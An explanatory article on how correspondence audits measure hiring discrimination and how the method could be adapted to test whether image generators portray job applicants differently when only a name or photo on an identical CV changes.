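# Testing image generators with hiring-discrimination audits: identical CVs that differ only in name or photo

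## How a correspondence audit measures hiring discrimination

A correspondence audit is a field experiment that measures discrimination in hiring. Researchers send real employers fictitious applications that match in every relevant respect except one, usually the applicant's name, and compare the replies. Economists and sociologists have used the method since about 1970 to study how employers treat applicants who differ in race, gender, age and other characteristics.

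Applications can also go to language models instead of employers, as in *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024) and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Researchers could give the same CVs to an image generator, which makes pictures from text, other pictures or both, and ask it to portray the applicant. The portrait would show an age, a build, a skin tone and clothes that the CV does not mention. Whether an audit of such portraits would measure discrimination depends on why the method works with employers.

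### From template to callback

The best-known correspondence audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), tested whether employers in Boston and Chicago responded differently to Black and white applicants.

They started from real CVs, all more than six months old, posted on two job-search websites by people looking for sales, administrative, clerical or customer service work. They removed names and contact details and used each CV as a template in the other city. For example, they adapted a Boston job seeker's CV for Chicago by writing in Chicago schools and employers. This kept the CVs realistic without exposing their owners. Before attaching any names, they sorted the templates into higher- and lower-quality pools, then widened the difference by adding a few extras to the better ones, such as a certificate or a foreign language.

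The name was the cue, the item that the experimenter deliberately varies. Bertrand and Mullainathan searched the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in various public places in Chicago, 30 per name, whether someone with that name was white, African-American or something else. The researchers dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names by frequency, because many people did not perceive them as Black.

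From July 2001 the team worked through the job advertisements in two Sunday newspapers. For each advertisement, they usually picked four suitable CV templates, two from each quality pool. They randomly gave one CV from each pool a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They also randomised the postal address, typeface, layout and cover letter style, then sent the CVs out, mostly by fax.

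The researchers rented voicemail lines, one for each combination of race, sex, city and CV quality, and used what employers said in their messages to match each one to an application. A callback was a phone call or email inviting the applicant to interview. The applicants' addresses were invented, so replies by post were lost, but several human resource managers confirmed that employers almost never sent interview invitations by post.

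A matched pair is two applications that are alike in everything relevant except the cue. In this experiment, the four CVs for each job came from different templates of comparable quality, because an employer would have noticed the same CV arriving under four names. The comparison was strict only over the whole experiment, where the same template carried a white-sounding name for some jobs and a Black-sounding name for others.

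### The callback gap and its causal reading

An arm of the experiment consists of all the trials that carry one version of the cue. The callback gap is the difference between two arms in the share of applications that get a positive reply.

Some notation shows what the subtraction achieves. Take any one application to any one job. Let Y₁ be the reply it would get under a white-sounding name and Y₀ the reply it would get under a Black-sounding name, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none. The quantity of interest is a difference between two expectations, or averages over all the applications in the study:

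callback gap = E(Y₁) − E(Y₀)

Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for a single application, because it reaches the employer under one name only. The records hold the actual reply, Y, and the arm, N, which is 1 for a white-sounding name and 0 for a Black-sounding one. The difference between the two observed callback rates breaks down as follows:

E(Y | N = 1) − E(Y | N = 0) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | N = 1) + { E(Y₀ | N = 1) − E(Y₀ | N = 0) }

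The term E(Y₁ − Y₀ | N = 1) is the effect of the name. The expression in braces is the difference that would exist between the arms even if every application had carried a Black-sounding name, because one arm happened to have stronger CVs or employers more eager to hire. Among real job seekers that difference can be large, and survey data cannot remove it because employers see things about applicants that surveys leave out. Assigning names at random removes it by making N unrelated to anything else about the CV or the job. The expression in braces then has an expected value of zero, and the effect among applications with white-sounding names equals the effect among all applications. Subtracting one observed rate from the other therefore estimates E(Y₁) − E(Y₀) without modeling how employers think.

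Readers can also check the randomisation by comparing the two groups of CVs. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the CVs with white-sounding names listed 7.86 years of experience on average and the others 7.83. In both groups, 72% listed a college degree.

Applications with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, with 2,435 applications in each group. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large (3.20 percentage points). Applicants with white-sounding names could expect about one callback for every 10 applications, and applicants with Black-sounding names about one for every 15. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a white-sounding name had roughly the same effect as eight more years of experience.

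The callback gap is an average, and it looks much less dramatic when the same data are examined one employer at a time. Of 1,323 advertisements, 83% produced no callback for anyone. Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. Since the CVs for each job also differed in their templates, some of those 157 uneven outcomes must reflect the CV or luck, and no single outcome proves anything about the employer.

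Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better CV helped white applicants more than Black applicants. With white-sounding names, the callback rate was 8.50% for lower-quality CVs and 10.79% for higher-quality ones. With Black-sounding names, it was 6.19% and 6.70%. This result is less certain than the main one, because even the increase for white applicants is only marginally significant (p = 0.056). When they instead ranked CVs by a statistical prediction of callbacks, both groups clearly benefited from a stronger CV, and white applicants still benefited more.

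### Applicants on paper and applicants in person

In an older kind of audit, researchers recruit pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, give them equivalent credentials, send them to interviews for the same jobs and record who gets an offer. These live audits follow hiring further than a correspondence audit can. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that callbacks are a crude measure of hiring outcomes and that they cannot translate the gap they found in callbacks into a gap in job offers or wages.

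Live audits have that reach but weaker control. The two members of a pair have to be identical in everything an employer might care about except race, so researchers match them on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle and train them for days to interview alike. Critics say many differences remain. The actors also know what the study is for. In one well-known audit, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination, and an actor who expects prejudice may unintentionally behave a little differently in the interview. Live audits are also expensive, and when a study can afford only a few pairs, one badly matched pair can drive the result.

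A correspondence audit that uses CVs without photographs controls for height, hairstyle and accent by leaving them out. Researchers can also swap the names on two CVs, which they cannot do with the race of two actors. The research assistants, like actors, know the purpose of the experiment, but a fixed protocol leaves them little room to influence the result. Each extra application costs little, so samples can run to thousands.

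### Large employers

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters wanted to identify which companies discriminate, so they needed many observations of each firm. They chose 108 very large US companies and aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They planned to send each vacancy eight applications in four pairs, with a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one application and a distinctively white name to the other.

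The researchers started with Bertrand and Mullainathan's list of first names, added more from a North Carolina database of speeding tickets, and counted a name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people with that name were of one race. Adding surnames from the 2010 census gave them about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender. After the first wave, software handled most of the submissions, filling in the companies' web forms and choosing each applicant's school, work history and date of birth at random.

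Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers had tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 points, or 50% of the Black callback rate in their study. The two gaps are fairly close in points but far apart in proportion, mainly because applicants in the later study heard back much more often, so a callback gap should be reported with its base rate.

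The gap also varied considerably across companies. After allowing for sampling error, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The worst fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. The average was even more misleading for gender, because some firms favoured men and others women. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

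These studies count different treatment as discrimination, whatever the motive. Economists separate taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership as a rough guide to productivity. Researchers cannot tell from a callback gap which type occurred. Kline and colleagues point out that, whichever type it is, an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision to make contact has nominally violated the US Civil Rights Act.

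Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analysed 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 advertisements, sent in 2016 and 2017. Black men faced a gap of 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. Each gap can be interpreted causally because names were randomly assigned within each advertisement. The contrast between management and office work is only descriptive, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, because tasks were not randomly assigned to jobs.

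They also randomised some credentials. In jobs where employers can screen against checkable criteria, an internship involving sales and client contact narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a set of programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. Neither credential narrowed the gap where screening relies more on personal judgement. The notation above assumes that the reply to one application does not depend on the other applications the researchers send to the same advertisement. Braun and colleagues tested this assumption and found no sign of interference between applications.

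### What hundreds of audits find together

To combine studies with very different base rates, meta-analysts usually work with a ratio. The positive response ratio divides the callback rate of the group under study by the callback rate of the comparison group:

positive response ratio = (callbacks ÷ applications, group under study) ÷ (callbacks ÷ applications, comparison group)

A value of 1 means equal treatment. Bertrand and Mullainathan's rates give 0.67, or a third fewer callbacks for Black-sounding names, which is equivalent to 50% more for white-sounding ones. The rates from the 108 large companies give 0.92.

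In *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, Quillian, Pager and colleagues pooled all 28 US field experiments they could find on African American or Latino applicants. Since 1989, white applicants had received on average 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinos. A later analysis by Lincoln Quillian and John Lee covered 90 studies and 174,000 applications from six Western countries. It found no overall change in discrimination over time, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023).

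IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* reports that, worldwide, ethnic minorities receive 29% fewer positive replies on average, and applicants of Middle Eastern or North African descent receive 41% fewer. Less attractive applicants receive 37% fewer, based mostly on experiments that used photographs to signal attractiveness. The average gender penalty is close to zero. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) also found no significant gender discrimination overall in 37 US audits with 243,202 applications, although results varied by type of occupation.

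Some of these averages are probably too high. Small studies are more likely to be published if they have striking results, which pulls a simple average away from zero. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) collected 3,418 estimates from 283 correspondence audits, covering over 1.4 million applications, and corrected for this bias. Many of the estimated penalties shrank and a few changed sign. After the analysis also adjusted for differences in study design, the penalty for Asian applicants fell to about 7%, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

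The newest meta-analysis, *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026), compares hiring with renting. It draws on 2,928 estimates from experiments published between 2000 and 2024, and finds racial and ethnic discrimination about 15% stronger among employers than among landlords. A check for small-study bias cut the difference to 7%, still with more discrimination among employers. The exact size of the penalty depends on the group, the country and the correction. But employers in many countries call back applicants with ethnic minority names less often, and this finding is about as well established as any in the field.

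### Four assumptions

Random assignment shows that the name caused the gap. To call the gap discrimination by employers against a group, a researcher has to make four more assumptions.

1. The cue changes one thing. Swapping the name alters what the employer believes about the applicant's race or gender, and no other belief that matters to the decision, such as one about social class. This condition goes by the name of information equivalence.

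2. The reader perceives the cue as intended. The employer notices the name and connects it with the group that the researcher had in mind.

3. The outcome is a decision by the party being tested. A callback is the employer's own act, and it gives or denies the applicant a chance at the job.

4. The comparison arm is a fair counterpart. The white-sounding name has to be the same sort of signal as the Black-sounding one, about as recognisable and about as ordinary within its own group, so that the gap between the arms reflects the groups and not an oddity of one set of names.

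## What an image generator does with a CV

In many image generators, a language model reads the request and any attached document and writes a description, from which a separate image model draws the picture. The image model may therefore never receive the applicant's name, which an employer would see at the top of the CV. Newer systems can use one model for both reading the request and drawing the picture. An auditor who does not know how the system handled the name cannot interpret a difference between two portraits, or the lack of one.

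### From CV to description to portrait

Suppose that the image model receives the description and nothing else. The chance of getting a certain kind of portrait from a CV, say a portrait of a woman, is then

P(portrait | CV) = Σ P(description | CV) × P(portrait | description)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every description the language model might write. Changing the name on the CV can change P(description | CV), the mix of descriptions, but not P(portrait | description), because the image model treats a description the same way whichever CV it came from. If the language model writes the same mix of descriptions for Emily as for Lakisha, both arms of the audit will get the same mix of portraits, and the audit will find no gap even if every portrait shows a white man.

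Developers sometimes instruct the language model to leave out the name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how names affect AI-written CV summaries, includes instructions that require the model to call the candidate "the applicant", use neutral pronouns and omit the name. An image model given such a summary would not receive the name, though the name could still have affected the summary's tone. A prompt template can also omit the name. *Putting a Face to the Issue* (2026) describes a tool that creates fictional users for software developers and generates portraits of those users with Google's Gemini. Its prompt templates have slots for age, occupation, clothing and a "gender hint", but none for a name.

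A language model can also replace the name with a group label. *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* (Kayser-Bril) reports that in spring 2024 the watchdog AlgorithmWatch entered the names of German candidates for the European Parliament into DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and collected 8,700 images. Programmers who used DALL-E could read the rewritten prompts, but ordinary users could not. A German sentence about Hannah Neumann giving a speech became an English one about "a blonde female politician". A short prompt about Martin Häusling became a paragraph about a middle-aged Caucasian man dining with two women and two men, each from a different ethnic group. If the rewriter converts two names into the same label, they are interchangeable to the image generator. Because these were real politicians, the rewriter may have drawn on knowledge of the person as well as the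 name, which it could not do for a fictitious applicant.

AlgorithmWatch found that names alone led the generators to show certain women in headscarves, and that some pictures contained Turkish, Armenian or Thai flags. It did not count how often this happened, because it considered age, gender and race too hard to assess reliably from images. The generators also treated some names as ordinary words, so prompts containing "Geese", "Rosa" or "Kindling" sometimes produced geese, roses or kindling. The same could happen with a CV from someone called Baker.

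### Why a portrait cannot leave gender out

An English sentence can describe "an accomplished academic" without indicating the person's gender, but a realistic headshot has to show a jaw, a hairline and skin of some colour, and most viewers will assign a gender, age and build to the person they see. These are invented traits, meaning visible features of the portrait that the CV does not state.

Researchers call a prompt underspecified when it leaves such features open. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) examines two ways a generator could handle such a prompt, both taken from earlier work by other researchers. Under "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the picture stays vague. Under "ambiguity in, diversity out", each picture is definite, but a set of pictures covers the possibilities.

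In October 2022, Fraser and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for portraits of people described in terms such as "a powerful person" or "a friendly person", and collected 408 images from each generator. Three annotators recorded gender, skin colour and age. At least one annotator found no visual cue to gender in 6% of the Midjourney and Stable Diffusion images and in none of the DALL-E images. The images without a cue typically showed someone facing away, a face behind an object or blurred features. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that asking for photographic portraits in colour made it difficult for the generators to produce such vague images. Asking for a professional headshot has the same effect.

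A single picture can't show how diverse a generator's output is. When Fraser and colleagues requested 24 portraits of "a person" from each system, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion tended to produce women and DALL-E men. All three favoured young, lighter-skinned people. Those versions are long out of date, but a headshot still has to show details of appearance that the text left out, so an auditor needs to run the same CV many times to see what a generator usually produces.

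### A pilot with twenty academic CVs

For *From job titles to jawlines*, a paper presented at a workshop in April 2025, Memon, Mujtaba and colleagues gave real CVs to ChatGPT and asked for portraits. They downloaded the CVs of 10 faculty members and 10 students from university pages and personal websites, then replaced first and last names with initials to keep the names from influencing the portraits.

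The researchers asked ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 for text and DALL-E 3 for pictures, for "an accurate headshot of a person who represents this resume". They told it to explain its choice of characteristics, then write a prompt for the headshot, then generate the image. They ran each CV twice, which produced 40 written prompts and 40 images. With the written prompts, they could look for bias in the text and the pictures separately.

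ChatGPT is a closed system, however, and they could not see whether DALL-E received the same prompt that ChatGPT displayed. As a check, they compared each prompt with its image on features such as clothing, accessories and surroundings:

match ratio = matched features ÷ all features compared = 0.94

A ratio this high makes it likely that DALL-E worked from the displayed prompt or something close to it. It is weaker evidence that the faces followed the text, since the features the paper lists are mostly clothing, accessories and background.

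The main analysis was qualitative. The team labelled what they noticed in the prompts and images with 63 codes, then discussed these and cut them to 38, grouped in six themes. Codes included "correct age inference" and "individual == man". Two coders applied the final list to a sample of passages with a Cohen's kappa of 0.814. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers did not want to assign genders themselves, so they had the AI system classify the apparent gender of each generated portrait and of the CV owner's real photograph.

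ChatGPT usually kept gender out of its prompts by writing "individual", "adult" or "person". One prompt described an accomplished academic in their mid-30s to early 40s, wearing a blazer, with neat hair, possibly glasses and a friendly but confident expression. According to the paper, DALL-E "invariably" drew a man from such prompts, but the system itself classified some of the 40 portraits as female. This happened more often when the CV contained clear gender markers or came from a stereotypically female field such as art history, so cutting names to initials had not removed every clue to gender. Memon and colleagues do not report how many portraits showed men.

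Most of the prompts also included formal clothes and glasses. Words like "confidence" and "knowledgeable" appeared more often with male portraits, and "approachability" and "kindness" with female ones.

The pilot lacks the cue that an audit would vary. Every CV had initials only, and none was submitted a second time with something changed, so there are no arms to compare. A chemist's portrait and an art historian's portrait come from CVs that differ throughout. Comparing a portrait with the owner's photograph tests whether the system guessed correctly, not whether a name would have changed the guess. The sample is also too small to characterise any single CV. If the system drew a man for a certain CV three times out of four, two runs would both produce men 56% of the time, which would look like a fixed rule.

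Memon and colleagues call their study speculative design, meaning that it uses a deliberately odd task to expose a system's assumptions. They write that the method "is not intended as a structured red-teaming or auditing tool", although others could develop it into one. They also hope that nobody will use portraits made from CVs to make decisions. To turn their procedure into an audit, a researcher would have to put names back on the CVs, swap them between runs and run each version many times. The portraits from the versions with initials could then serve as defaults, showing what a generator draws without a name or photo.

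### Which stage supplies the gender

The pilot suggests that the image model makes the person a man when the language model's description leaves gender open. A larger data set, from Spennemann's (2025) *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*, supports this. Spennemann asked ChatGPT-4o and DALL-E for images of "a typical librarian" or "a typical curator". ChatGPT wrote a description for each image, and Spennemann saved the two together, giving 680 pairs.

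| Gender information in ChatGPT's description | Images | Men drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 40 | 3 (8%) |
| Male | 39 | 37 (95%) |
| "Male or female" | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| Tailored suit, no gender | 7 | 7 (100%) |
| Blazer, no gender | 104 | 99 (95%) |
| Clothes for either gender, such as a cardigan | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| None | 412 | 308 (75%) |

The paper's text puts the share of men at 84.9% for descriptions without any gender information, but the counts work out to 75%. Of the 493 men in the data set, 308 came from these descriptions and only 37 from descriptions that specified a man. About 70% of librarians and curators in English-speaking countries are women, so DALL-E's images did not match the gender balance of the professions either. No description mentioned ethnicity, and DALL-E drew white people in all but seven of the 680 images.

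The blazers make it harder to claim that a description is gender-neutral. ChatGPT did not give them only to men. In a separate set of 200 images of women in cultural jobs, it put a blazer in 28.5% of the descriptions. But when a description included a blazer and did not state a gender, DALL-E almost always drew a man. The blazers were not assigned at random, so other wording in those descriptions may account for part of the difference between 75% and 95%. The prompt that Memon and colleagues print as an example of gender-neutral text includes a blazer. If a language model described Emily in a cardigan and Greg in a blazer, it could pass on the gender of each name to the image generator without using a gendered word.

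DALL-E does not always draw what a description specifies. Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, checked 710 attributes that ChatGPT had specified in descriptions of curators and of women in cultural jobs. DALL-E got 15.6% of them wrong. The error rate was 15.0% for clothes and glasses and 32.4% for age and hair. The match ratio of 0.94 in the CV pilot therefore probably overstates how closely DALL-E followed descriptions of the person. Some of the age errors may be ChatGPT-4o's rather than DALL-E's, because Spennemann used ChatGPT-4o to estimate ages from the images. DALL-E was more reliable on gender, contradicting the stated gender in 5 of 79 cases in the librarian and curator images.

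Not every system writes out a description. In some, a language model converts the prompt directly into an embedding, a list of numbers that steers the image model. The language model does this under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, represent the process in two steps:

e = f(u; s)  and  x = g(e, ε)

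Here u is the user's prompt, s the system prompt, e the embedding, x the image and ε the random noise the image model starts from. A seed is the number that fixes this noise, so someone can repeat a run exactly.

Park and colleagues tested four models that use a language model in this way and four that use simpler text encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts, ranging from "a botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten images per prompt with fixed seeds. A separate AI model recorded gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Their bias score runs from 0, an even mix of groups, to 1, the maximum skew. The systems with language models scored higher at every level of detail, but they differ from the others in more than the text stage, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

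A better test is to remove only the system prompt. When Park and colleagues did this and decoded the embeddings into words, far fewer gendered terms appeared, but the pictures hardly changed. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5. The demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the image 64% of the time, though some of that agreement is coincidence if both lean male. The paper reasonably describes system prompts as a pathway for bias, but most of the skew remained without them. Instructions can reduce bias more when they actively ask for variety. The researchers' method, which writes new instructions for each prompt, lowered the scores to 0.844 and 0.790. A fixed fairness instruction raised them slightly when the prompt named only an occupation.

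They also found more skew when prompts were more detailed, and a CV is much more detailed than "a botanist". Specifying one attribute tended to narrow the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often came out as a white woman with blonde hair. A name that signals only gender to a human reader could therefore also change the hair and skin in the portrait.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, investigated whether the bias in a model that processes text and generates images came from its language model or from the encoder and decoder that convert between images and tokens, which are small units of a picture. The language model continues the user's text by predicting these image tokens one after another, and the decoder turns the finished sequence into an image.

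They worked with a model called VILA-U. First they fed its encoder a balanced set of face photographs and found that a simple classifier could recover the gender from the encoder's output, so that component preserved the information. When a prompt specified a group, the finished pictures also showed that group. They then compared the image tokens for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a professor" with the tokens for versions that specified a group. To measure the distance between two sets of tokens, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

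D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The tokens for neutral prompts were closest to those for whichever group the model usually drew. If "firefighter" produced mostly men, its tokens resembled those for "male firefighter" before the decoder ran.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model, which in VILA-U also composes the picture. This is compatible with Spennemann's result, because in both systems the step that composes the picture determines the gender when the text does not specify it. In the rewritten prompts that AlgorithmWatch collected, by contrast, the text already specified a gender and hair colour. An auditor can distinguish the two cases only by saving the intermediate text, and a model that goes directly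 from CV to image tokens may not produce any.

### Image systems in late 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests with underspecified prompts such as "a doctor". For prompts about individuals, 79% of the people in the new model's images were male and 67% were white, compared with 86% and 90% for DALL-E 3. OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times, and only 46% of the prompts produced more than one gender. A cue with a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in the other 54%, where the model drew the same gender every time.

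Other systems have different defaults. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), three of the four models drew mostly men as chief executives, pilots and scientists, while DALL-E favoured women. The job matters at least as much as the system. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male professions and in 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. The job titles on a CV may therefore strongly affect the depicted gender even without a name, so an auditor has to hold them constant.

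The two-stage route is still in use, even though some models can now do everything themselves. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes one interface that sends a prompt directly to the image model, gpt-image-2.5, and another that goes through a general language model. On the second route, the language model automatically revises the prompt, and developers can read the revised version. xAI similarly lets developers have its language model write the image prompt or supply one directly. The direct route tests the image model, while the route through a language model is closer to what someone gets by uploading a CV to a chatbot. An audit could find different results on the two routes for the same pair of names.

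A name can also affect the portrait through web search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can reason and search the web before generating an image. A search for a fictitious applicant could turn up real people with the same name, and the portrait might then reflect one of them.

A system might also refuse the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the version released in September 2026, describes checks before and after image generation for content such as sexual, hateful or violent images. A headshot of an invented job applicant doesn't obviously fit any of the listed categories, but refusals could still depend on the name. When AlgorithmWatch ran its test in 2024, Midjourney rejected any prompt containing "Trump", although many people share that surname. If a generator refuses one group of CVs more often than the other, the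 remaining portraits no longer come from comparable sets of CVs, so an audit should include refusals in its results.

Unlike the 2025 addendum, the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no tests of the race, gender or age of the people depicted. No published study appears to have given a current image system matched CVs that differ only in a name or photo. The closest recent work is *PopResume* (2026), which contains 60,884 artificial CVs for five jobs. For one test, the researchers added generated headshots and had a model that reads text and images score the applications. They made the headshots from prompts that stated an age, race and gender, so the image generator was never given a CV.

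## What a name changes besides race or gender

Besides race and gender, a name may give an employer an impression of the applicant's age, religion, family background or country of birth. In a portrait, the same associations can show up as grey hair, a headscarf or a cheap suit.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a formal definition of the assumption that a cue changes only one belief. Let N again stand for the name, 1 if it sounds white and 0 if it sounds Black. Let Bᵢ stand for employer i's background beliefs, meaning beliefs about anything relevant except the applicant's race. Information equivalence holds if, for every employer,

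Bᵢ(N = 1) = Bᵢ(N = 0)

If two names suggest different classes or ages as well as different races, beliefs about any of these can influence the reply. The callback gap is still a real effect of the name, but it could be larger or smaller than the effect of perceived race, or even opposite in sign.

Dafoe and colleagues expect the equality to fail often. People know which attributes tend to go together, so when they learn one they revise their beliefs about the others. In one experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read "democracy" also thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be a US ally, although the basic version of the text mentioned none of this. Asking people to treat the situation as a general one made little difference.

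In this kind of check, called a placebo test, the researcher asks about beliefs that the cue should not affect and compares the answers between arms. Dafoe and colleagues also ran one on names, with a welfare applicant called, for example, Emily or Latoya. Some respondents saw only the name and a few details about the applicant's children. Others also saw a "Worker Quality Assessment", rated poor or excellent. With the assessment, respondents' beliefs about the two applicants' work experience and criminal record were more alike, but their beliefs still differed on whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

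Like the assessment, but in more detail, a CV fixes what the reader believes about the applicant's schooling and employment. This is one reason names may be a cleaner cue to race or gender in hiring audits than in studies that give little other information. But few CVs mention the applicant's parents or religion, and an employer or a model can still guess at both from the name.

### What people infer from names

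Names do carry some information about family background. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, analysed over sixteen million births in California between 1961 and 2000. They scored each first name on an index:

Black name index = 100 × P(name | Black) ÷ [P(name | Black) + P(name | white)]

The index scores a name 0 if only white children received it, 50 if it was equally common in both groups, and 100 if only Black children received it. The average score for Black children rose from 60.9 in 1961–67 to 71.0 in 1989–2000. In the 1960s, scores had little to do with a family's circumstances. By the 1980s and 1990s, high scores were more common among children whose mothers were young, unmarried and less educated.

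However, the link is weak. For births from 1989 on, a long list of family, hospital and neighbourhood characteristics explained only about 9% of the variation in the index, so an employer who guessed an applicant's background from the first name would often be wrong. In the journal version, Fryer and Levitt (2004) found no negative relationship between a distinctively Black name and later life outcomes after controlling for circumstances at birth. They think this is compatible with the audits, because an employer who meets an applicant no longer needs the name to learn the applicant's race.

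For an audit, what readers believe about a name matters more than who has it. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans online which race or ethnicity they associated with a series of names. The survey covered 200 first names, most from New York birth records. When no surname was given, respondents identified the Black names as Black 75.0% of the time and the white names as white 87.3% of the time. Adding a typically Black surname raised the rate for Black names to 82.5%, and adding a typically white one lowered it to 66.5%.

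The mother's education made a bigger difference. Respondents recognised Black names 91.8% of the time when the name was most typical of less educated mothers, such as DaShawn or Lakisha, but only 59.5% of the time when it was most typical of more educated mothers, such as Nia or Malcolm. A researcher who selects the most recognisable Black names will therefore tend to select names from poorer families. White names, by contrast, were easier to recognise when they were given by more educated mothers, so selecting the most recognisable names for both races widens the class difference between the two sets of CVs.

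Gaddis found 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Researchers had pretested how people perceived the names in only 17.5% of them. More than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study or from another published list.

In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked about class directly, using five surveys to collect 151,899 judgements from 11,530 people on 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. An earlier study by Landgrave and Weller had covered only 12 names, all male. Crabtree and colleagues found that respondents expected people with white or Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then people with Hispanic names.

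In one of the surveys, respondents also learned what qualification the person had. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names when both had a high school diploma or a state university degree. An Ivy League degree made the difference considerably smaller but did not remove it. So adding an ordinary degree to both CVs in a pair may not make the applicants look equally middle class.

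It is less clear whether these beliefs influence decisions. Survey respondents thought about the class of a name because they were asked to, and a hiring manager may never do so. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names in their study. Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* tested this with an audit that used many aliases, and Crabtree and colleagues cite it as evidence that any class signal in the names did not influence recipients. Although the surveys establish that people can infer class from a name, they do not establish that class explains the callback gap.

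Names also suggest age. Sasha Shen Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal an age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. Birth records are a poor guide to how old a name sounds, because the age people associate with a name often differs from the average age of those who have it. This matters more for portraits than for callbacks. If the white names in an audit sound older, the generator may draw older faces for them, and an auditor could mistake this effect of age for a difference in how the generator depicts the two races.

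Religion and foreign origin are harder to separate from ethnicity. A name like Mohammed suggests all three, and no surname will remove the religious association. When AlgorithmWatch tested image generators with politicians' names, the images included headscarves and foreign flags, which suggests that the generators make such associations too.

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. The ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, so an auditor can use the database to look for Black and white names that people rate similarly on other traits.

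### What a model infers from a name

These ratings come from people, and a model may respond to a name differently. A new name has a new spelling, which the model may split into a different number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) examined a search model that scores how well a document matches a query. On professional profiles, swapping one name for another changed the score by 11.4% on average, substituting an invented string changed it by 13.7%, and altering a number changed it by only 1.5%. These figures are rough because each condition had only five swap pairs, but they show that a meaningless string can shift a model's output about as much as a name from another group. An auditor can gauge this effect with placebo swaps, which exchange two names from the same group.

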